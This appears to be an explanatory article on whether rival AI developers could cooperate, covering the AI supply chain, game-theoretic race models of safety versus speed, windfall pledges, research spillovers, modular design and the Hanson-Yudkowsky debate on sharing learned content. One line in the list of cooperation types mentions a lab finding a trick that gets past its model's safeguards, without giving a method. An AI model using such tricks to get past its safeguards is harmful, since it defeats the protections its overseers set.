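# Cooperation and division of labour among organisations developing advanced AI

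## What developing advanced AI involves and which parts can be shared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several large companies and a greater number of small research groups are trying to build it. The leading companies, called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They compete for customers, engineers and chips, and duplicate much of each other's work. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments by an international group of experts. Whether labs could divide this work depends first on what it involves.

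### The steps of production

Developing advanced AI starts with chips. Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of the supply chain, traces the chain further back through electricity to the mining of minerals, and treats each layer as a separate market. Companies can buy and sell chips like other goods if governments allow the sale. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could get permission to sell them in China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes that plan among thousands of dealings in a public map of who supplies whom in the industry.

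The chips go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing on a huge scale. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, notes that nearly all AI deployments depend on such cloud companies for computing, storage and networks. A large training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Some labs own the machines and others rent them, so firms already buy and sell computing time routinely.

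Developers and hired data workers then prepare the training data. They collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and label examples. Contractors do much of this work. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has prepared training data for four competitors, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Datasets are easy to copy, but people dispute who owns the material in them and who may license it, especially when it comes from users or from fields like healthcare.

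Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The lab feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections each time the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights, make up a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is a useful assistant. The frontier labs do this step themselves, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

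The file for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary disk drive, but running the model is harder. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, suggests using 64 or more specialised processors, according to a summary of its September 2026 report in the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also counted 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Recipients can use such models and train them further, but cannot repeat the process that produced them.

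Post-training covers the later stages, which shape a model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, using either people's judgements or automatic checks of whether a sum is right or a program works. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but far more labour per unit of computing, and it can start from an existing base model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, using K3 as the base. According to the technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot ran a new round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replaced some of the network's internal layers. Moonshot did both stages itself, so this example shows only that they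 can be separated technically.

Companies do split the stages in a more limited way, when a supplier and its clients produce a model together. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. OpenAI supplies the base model and the computing power for fine-tuning, while the firms supply documents and expertise and sell the result to their own customers.

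Developers can also copy some of another model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. A lab that sells its model's answers therefore also shares some of the model's abilities, even if it doesn't want to. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads abilities without directly improving the best models.

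Developers test a model throughout post-training, adjusting it until it meets their specifications. Labs do much of this testing in-house, and outside firms also sell evaluations. Test results are easy to share, but sharing the questions is riskier because a model trained on them will get a high score that is a poor measure of its ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models from all the major labs, now bases 60 per cent of its main index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. Outsiders can run many such tests through the same connection that paying customers use, without a copy of the weights.

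In deployment, the developer combines one or more models with other software and releases the product to users. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A lab can publish a model's weights, or keep them and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI serves its models through Google's cloud and others, and IBM builds them into the platform its consultants use. After release, developers watch for failures and use what they learn in the next update.

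All of these steps rely on software that is already shared. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) shows how 48 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, fit together into a complete AI system, from collecting data to running the finished model for users.

Almost every step produces something that another organisation could use, but what a lab gives up by sharing depends on what it shares. A lab that lends out its processors can't use that capacity in the meantime. If it shares data, weights, training methods or test results, it still has them afterwards and loses only the advantage of being the only one with them. For two companies selling rival products, that advantage may be worth more than the machines.

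### Vertical and horizontal division

In a division of labour, different organisations do different parts of one piece of work and use each other's results. The AI industry has had a vertical division of labour from the start, with each organisation specialising in one step of a supply chain. Chip makers sell to cloud providers, cloud providers to labs, and labs to firms that build applications. Horizontal division, between organisations at the same step, such as two frontier labs, is rare.

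The map by Cen and colleagues gives an idea of how dense the vertical links are. After filtering, it contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties from November 2022 to October 2026, most of them partnerships, supplies of goods or services, and investments. The best-connected tenth of companies accounts for about 80 per cent of the ties between companies. The "partnership" category is broad and includes vertical links. The paper's example is IBM's use of OpenAI's models in its consulting platform, which most people would call a customer relationship.

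A language model extracted the map's ties from public, mostly English-language documents, so the map misses private deals. Rival labs may exchange more than they disclose, and the map cannot show how much. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right on every point, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had a wrong status.

An AI developer's supplier is often also its rival. Google trains its own frontier models and also runs OpenAI's on its cloud. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and for years it mostly ran other companies' models on its cloud. At the start of December 2026, it released a strong open-weight model of its own, as reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. Rivals can do business on a vast scale when a contract sets out what each side gets, but they seldom work on the same model or rely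 on each other's research in place of their own.

Horizontal cooperation comes in four kinds, which ask for different amounts of trust.

- Exchanging information means telling each other what one knows while everyone carries on with their own work: a lab finds a trick that gets past its model's safeguards and warns its competitors.
- Dividing tasks means that each does a part and uses the others' parts: one lab pretrains a base model and a second lab does the post-training.
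- Pooling resources means putting money, machines, data or staff into a common stock: two labs pay for one data centre and train a single model in it.
- Agreeing limits means promising to hold back: several labs put off their next, larger training run until outside testers have examined the current models.

These kinds of cooperation can overlap. A pooled laboratory will divide tasks among its staff, and an agreed limit is worth little unless the parties share enough information to check that everyone is keeping to it.

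People who favour cooperation usually argue that it would reduce duplicated work and improve safety. If three labs each pay for a similar pretraining run, the money for two of those runs might have gone to something else. Some repetition is useful, since independent attempts expose each other's mistakes and a second method may beat the first. The saving is therefore less than the full cost of the two extra runs. On safety, a lab that fears losing a race has a motive to skimp on precautions. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut".

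Hassabis's remark appears in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues on a meeting held by the non-profit Foresight Institute in San Francisco in June 2019. In a session on China, the researcher Brian Tse named three ways developers in China and abroad might work together to reduce risk: partnerships between individual labs, consortia of companies and universities, and communities of experts. Tse thought that firms and researchers could keep talking even while their governments quarrelled. Participants in the session also worried that a well-meant technical exchange might help the other country's military.

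### Who the developers are

How hard any of this would be depends on how many parties there are. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched publications, company databases and code repositories and found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. About half were in private corporations. Almost half were in the United States, five were in China, and 20 spanned more than one country. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

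Although the 72 projects were scattered, many were linked through shared staff, a common parent organisation or joint work. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw reasons to expect that the projects could cooperate on safety, including these links, partly shared goals and the projects' concentration in the US and allied countries. However, most of the projects were doing nothing about safety, and a few openly dismissed the subject. Fitzgerald and colleagues treated 72 as a minimum because their survey relied on public, mainly English-language sources.

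The 72 teams were not all doing the same job, though. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online overview by the AGI researcher Pei Wang (2007, updated February 2026), sorts projects by what they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve practical problems, a set of mental functions, or general principles of rationality. The best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach another. Two projects with different goals would therefore have had little work to divide and little duplication to avoid.

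The duplication argument is stronger now, because the leaders have converged on one approach. Wang gives all large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, a single entry in the list of AGI projects because they are so alike at that level of description. As of December 2026, the three leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 18 November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The order depends on the test, and a week later *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. The next developers are Meta, xAI, Amazon and Mistral in the West, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

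The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score. By that method, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found an average lag of four months since January. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

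The true gap is larger than these figures for two reasons. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The top open-weight models also need a large amount of hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best one for a single processor scored 23 points below.

The field is therefore much narrower at the top than the 2020 count suggests. Three companies could between them cover the current frontier, so an agreement to share work might need only those three. If they agreed to hold back instead, they would soon need Moonshot to join, because it is about three months behind and gives its weights away.

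## When rival labs gain from cooperating

Three companies could cover the current frontier between them, but each would have to expect to gain more by cooperating than by continuing alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when companies would expect this. Several models of competition in AI build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

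### A race in which safety costs speed

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, everyone faces a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the winner's AI comes first.

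A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, as long as the win is safe. At e = 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster. Enmity can be high without any ill will, for example when a lab would go bankrupt if it came second.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower must choose a level lower than the leader's by more than the lead, so the best it can do is win with a safety of just under s − lead. That is also its expected payoff, since a safe win is worth 1. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's safe win. Undercutting therefore pays when

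s − lead > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of lead/e, capped at 1. A lower level would add risk for no benefit, because the leader is winning anyway. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but leave out most of these steps.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower can expect a payoff of 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader or not, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could expect almost 0.4 by undercutting it, more than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. Halving e to 0.25, which means the teams mind losing half as much, lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.8 and cuts the risk of disaster to 20 per cent.

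Both teams would gain from cooperating here. At e = 0.5, if both could commit to full safety, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. Without a commitment they can't reach this outcome, because a follower facing a fully safe leader could undercut it and get almost 0.8. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader chooses full safety anyway, so the teams have nothing to negotiate.

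Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities are random, between 0 and a maximum. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 1, which means that full safety slows a team by as much as the difference in speed between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
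|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every row, since the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. With a maximum of 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is then 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are rarely all weak.

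The more surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Cutting a few precautions then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, whereas for a team that knows it is just behind, the same cut can win the race. Today's labs are closest to the bottom row, because anyone can compare their released models within days, although they know less about the models their rivals haven't released.

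### Five things that make cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, described this kind of race as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. They used "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, which companies could do while still competing on research and products. They named five factors that make such cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to something in the race model.

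Two of the factors reduce enmity, e, which is the loss from coming second as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. If W is the value of winning, L the value of a rival's safe win and D the value of a disaster, then e = (W − L)/(W − D). When W is 100, L is 50 and D is 0, e is 0.5. Shared upside means that everyone gains a lot when all cooperate, so it raises L. If L rises to 75, e falls to 0.25. Shared downside means that everyone loses a lot when all defect, so it lowers D. If D falls to −100, with L back at 50, e also falls to 0.25. In both cases the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but the disaster is worse in the second case.

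Low exposure means a careful company loses little if its rivals turn out to be careless. In the model, a team loses the race by being careful because each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. If that reduction were half as large, the same lead would have the effect of one twice its size, and the leader could again choose a safety level of 0.8. Shared safety tools might have this effect by making precautions quicker to take.

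Low advantage means that a company gains little by defecting when others cooperate. A follower gains es − lead by undercutting, so the gain shrinks with a longer lead or a smaller difference between coming first and coming second. Against a fully safe leader at e = 0.5, the follower gains 0.3 with a lead of 0.2 and 0.1 with a lead of 0.4.

The model has no term for the remaining factor, trust. Trust helps only when each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does. In a race that the teams run once, the follower would rather undercut the leader on safety, even if it were certain that the leader would choose full safety.

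### Sharing the prize in advance

An AI company could promise to share its future profits before anyone knows which company will succeed. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a binding contract under which an AI firm would give away a substantial part of its profits if they reached an unprecedented level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. They were mainly concerned about unemployment and inequality. Because such profits are unlikely, the expected cost of signing is low, and for this reason they believe American corporate law allows it.

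Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to the race model. Let p be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d be how much firms mind the money going to good causes, from 0 (as good as winning it themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge multiplies enmity, e, by (1 − p)/(1 − pd). With a lead of 0.2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, a pledge of about 65 per cent reduces enmity to 0.2. That equals the lead, so the leader can choose full safety. Its expected payoff then rises from 0.4 to 0.87, even though it has promised to give away most of the prize.

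The result depends heavily on d. If firms see no value in the donations (d = 1), the multiplier is 1 and the pledge does nothing to slow the race. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe also gains nothing by signing. For other firms, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up money alone. Enforcement is harder, because a company with profits on that scale might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

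In October 2026 Anthropic announced a similar plan. It would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, subject to shareholder approval, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent. Portfolio's *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak is fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026) compared the plan with the windfall clause but noted that the fund grows with the share price, while the clause depends on profits earned. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't settled how it would choose the beneficiaries.

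The fund is too small to do much to calm a race. If every rival matched a 5 per cent pledge, the leader's safety in the example above would rise from 0.40 to 0.42. Anthropic says that about 20 per cent of its shares are set aside for public benefit, including pledges by founders and employees. If every rival matched that, the leader's safety would rise to 0.48.

### Joint research when knowledge leaks

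Labs might also cooperate to get more research done. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed that two firms may spend more on research when they plan it together than when they plan it separately, even though planning together lets them avoid doing the same work twice.

In their model, two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do to lower its production costs, then how much to produce. If one firm's research cuts its own unit cost by £1, it also cuts the rival's by £β, where β is between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of research costs more than the last.

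A firm's research helps its rival because the leak lowers the rival's costs, but it also hurts the rival because the firm's own lower costs let it take sales. The benefit to the rival outweighs the harm when β is above 0.5. A firm that decides alone ignores both effects, while firms that plan research together to maximise their joint profit take both into account. They therefore do more research than they would separately if β is above 0.5, and less if it is below. Either way, they still compete on sales.

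The difference can be large. For one choice of demand and research costs (in their notation, a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2), the formulas give these amounts of research per firm:

| Share of benefit that leaks (β) | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

When joint planning raises research, it also raises production, so customers gain. Separate research comes closer than joint planning to what is best for society when leakage is low. This last point was wrong in the 1988 paper because of a reversed inequality, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum of the same title.

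The erratum also discusses why β varies. General, early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific product, and knowledge flows more freely between partners than between strangers. In a fully integrated laboratory, β reaches 1. If two firms with β = 0.2 agree only on research budgets, each firm's research falls from 2.6 to 1.6, but if they also share all their results, which raises β to 1, it rises to 4.0.

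Some knowledge about AI spreads to competitors through published methods, downloadable weights and distillation, while labs guard the details of their training data and methods. By this reasoning, labs would do more research on general safety methods if they planned it together, because competitors can quickly copy the results. Coordinating budgets for secret training methods would probably reduce research on them.

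In the economists' model, more research is good for society, apart from its cost. In the race model, research that makes AI more capable also brings the danger closer, so a leak that discourages companies from doing it may be welcome. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves everyone closer to the danger, so the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that in practice labs delay publication and keep some findings private.

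### Longer races and smaller prizes

In the 2013 model, teams choose once, only the first to finish wins a prize, and more safety always means less speed. Askell and colleagues doubted that only the first would win, because companies that enter a market later can copy the pioneer and often do better. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. If the same were true of AI, a lab would lose less of its advantage by taking precautions.

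Later models describe the conflict between speed and safety in more detail. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between the two. When the same total resources are spread over more and smaller firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

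In Gan's model, arriving first improves a lab's chance of leading the market but doesn't guarantee it. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent.

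These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed, so we can't infer from the model how hard real labs are racing. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing for capability research. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

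The model separates two reasons for racing. Labs want the prize for arriving early, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. The risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent if the prize no longer depended on speed, or to 33 per cent if each lab instead counted all of the danger from its own research. Either change helps a great deal because the two reasons multiply each other. With the same strength of competition, the risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53 per cent for two to 81 per cent for four.

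Gan also tested what happens if all labs must spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety instead of 5 per cent. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but the labs regain some speed by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. They can do this easily because the model gives them no income from serving customers during the race, whereas real labs would have to give up revenue.

The conclusions change more when firms can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, in a race with no finish line. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance its AI. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

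Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half racing speed. A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety makes 0.5 more progress per unit of time. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The firm's own extra progress, taken alone, raises its profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The cutoffs for the rate of disaster in a race are therefore 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain joint restraint, because either would do better by racing. Above 1, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not, since even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

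Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are stable. Each firm would prefer that both hold back, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing is worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a disaster rate of 0.9, it loses about 1.5 per cent of its expected profit. Trust matters in this range because a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description because racing increases the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race. This objection fits the middle range of risk well. When the risk is low, however, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race regardless of what they are told about trust, so the objection's force depends heavily on how dangerous the labs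 believe their work to be.

Their result on information also differs from the earlier one. If firms can hide new models for some time before releasing them, a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, when risk is capped, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of each other only to work out how much safety to give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to detect when a rival has stopped holding back, which matters for any pacing agreement.

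Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This fits the 2013 model, in which the follower's temptation to undercut forces the leader to take risks.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar game, based on work by Domingos and Han. Unsafe development earns a company more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises its risk of losing everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The language models played more extreme strategies than people, so they are a poor substitute for human players in such research. A company's unsafe choices endanger only its own winnings, so the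 game lacks the shared disaster that gives Fudenberg and Koh's firms a reason to hold back.

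## Whether AI components built by different groups can be combined

Two labs can divide a job only if the parts they build separately work together. Software engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they addressed it with interfaces. An interface is an agreed description of what a component sends and receives, which lets other people use the component without knowing how it works internally.

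### What makes a job divisible

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used a small indexing program to show that the way people divide a job determines how independently they can work on it. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the results in alphabetical order. "Red brick house" also appears as "brick house red" and "house red brick", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

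The obvious design divides the program into steps that read, rotate, sort and print the text, and gives each step to a different programmer. All the steps use the same tables in the computer's memory, with the characters packed four to a slot, so the programmers have to agree on the layout of these tables before anyone can start. If they later decide to pack the characters differently, they have to change the code for every step.

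In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text and the others get what they need through requests, such as one for the third character of the second word of line five. That module's programmer can change how the text is stored without telling anyone. The groups need to agree only on the names of the requests and the kinds of values that go with them, so they can begin work much earlier. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

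Hiding information slows a program down through constant requests between modules, unless programmers use special tools to remove the overhead. It is also easy to hide too little. Parnas found that his own interface unnecessarily fixed the order in which the rotation module listed its results, which ruled out a module that produced the rotations already in alphabetical order.

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) shows how to value modular designs. In the paper, "design rules" are the shared decisions that every builder must follow. Decisions inside a hidden module affect nobody else, so builders can replace that module when a better one comes along and otherwise keep the old one. This resembles a financial option, which its owner can use or ignore.

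Suppose a system has two parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to be worth £10 million more or £10 million less than the old one. If the parts are separate modules, the builders can keep only the improvements, so they gain an average of £5 million per part, or £10 million in total. If the parts depend on each other, the builders must accept or reject both new versions together. They then gain £20 million a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £5 million.

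A second team working on the same module also adds value, because the chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Some of the duplication among AI labs would therefore be useful if they could all adopt the best version of each part. Clark and Baldwin weigh these gains against the cost of running the experiments and creating the modular plan. The gain is also smaller for a part that many others depend on, because replacing it disrupts them.

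Companies tend to divide along the same lines as their technology. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether people whose tasks depend on each other also have close organisational ties, such as a common employer or a shared office. Among the studies that described firms and industries, 70 per cent found strong evidence of this pattern, 22 per cent found partial evidence and 8 per cent found none. The pattern is a correlation, so a company's structure may shape its product, or the reverse.

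By contrast, researchers did not find the pattern in 56 per cent of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which are in software. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools that let people coordinate without belonging to the same organisation. Companies can also work together on closely connected tasks if they build a long-term relationship to support it. Rival AI labs seldom have such a relationship, so they would find it easiest to share parts that need little discussion once the interface is fixed.

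### The 2008 dispute over learned content

AI makes the interface harder to define because the most valuable part of a learning system is learned rather than written, in a form that its builders did not choose and may not understand. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether different AI systems could exchange this learned content. They later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

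Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly discussed "foom", a very fast rise in the intelligence of an AI that improves itself. Hanson expected many specialised systems to trade skills and improvements, which would spread progress through the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected trade to be so difficult that a single system could get far ahead of everyone else.

In his post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky began by doubting that there would be many narrow specialist AIs to trade with. A human ability comes from many specialised parts of the brain passing information to each other. He thought an AI that could do biology research roughly as people do would need most of a whole mind, and could then learn other jobs too. He compared expecting it to do only biology to expecting an economy that can make toasters to be unable to make light bulbs.

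Yudkowsky then pointed out that the author of a chess program could at the time get a database of past games, but nobody sold ready-made learned content to plug into a new system. He attributed this to each system forming its own concepts. If two copies of the same program both see an apple for the first time and build further ideas on what they saw, they store these ideas in what are effectively different languages. They could start to build a common language by identifying the concept that each formed from the same apple, but this would take work.

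Transferring learning between systems with different architectures, or basic designs, would be harder still. A builder would find it easier to retrain the new system from scratch on standard examples, especially as computing became cheaper. Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to code improvements, since a change that helps one program may make no sense in another. He argued that systems clever enough to understand and adapt each other's improvements could already do AI research themselves, and that the fast rise would have begun by then.

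Yudkowsky allowed several exceptions. Systems could share raw data, and a few general algorithms did spread widely. A family of systems with the same code could exchange learned content if someone designed them to. Superintelligent systems might eventually overcome the translation problem.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that a new technology usually starts in a wide variety of styles and then converges. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, they settle on a few approaches, and each new user of an approach gives others more reason to choose it. Hanson argued that the variety Yudkowsky saw at AGI conferences came from visionaries, and that commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share code.

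He also thought a good design was only part of what an intelligent system needs. He expected AI to contain a great deal of accumulated detail, as cells and developed economies do. Groups that shared standards could, in his view, add to each other's improvements and would usually beat loners who started from scratch. In an earlier post he had listed shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together, because they help each firm understand and use what leaks from the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that differences in design would work against this.

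Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed more than their debate suggests. Yudkowsky allowed for trade within one family of systems, and Hanson expected most systems to end up in a family. They still disagreed about whether a common design would be enough. Yudkowsky's apple example was about two copies of one program, so that part of his argument would still apply even if every system shared one design.

### Attempts at a common architecture

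Hanson's favourite example of shared content was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat had concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. His team would write common sense by hand as statements in formal logic, and an inference engine would draw conclusions from them. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, the team would link the entries for Bob and engineers through a relation meaning "works as". One group would supply this general knowledge, and everyone else could build applications on it.

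Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after a decade the Cyc team had spent a person-century on the project and written about a million rules covering about 100,000 general concepts. He guessed that most applications needing common sense would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks. He also expected Cyc to begin learning by reading once it knew enough. Liu (2025) reports in *Obituary for Cyc* that it never did, and that the project ultimately took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million statements.

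Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system that let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic search for patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had an infection after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to show why each patient matched. But the developers had to add new medical knowledge and build a new way to enter questions, so the shared knowledge base saved them only part of the work.

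Other researchers had little chance to build on Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) blamed its restrictive licence for limiting the growth of an open community. OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of Cyc's knowledge. They also noted that knowledge written in one logical notation is hard to use in a system built for another. Ordinary tools can convert a picture from one file format to another, but no such tools exist for most formal knowledge. Yudkowsky's translation problem arose here even though people had written every statement themselves.

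More than 50 researchers at a workshop still wanted a shared knowledge resource, and their paper proposed an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library, with agreed conventions for contributors. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, suggested combining language models with Cyc's style of reasoning, because a person can check each step of a formal argument and see where its premises came from. Under these proposals, Cyc's methods would check and supplement other systems, a much smaller role than Lenat had planned.

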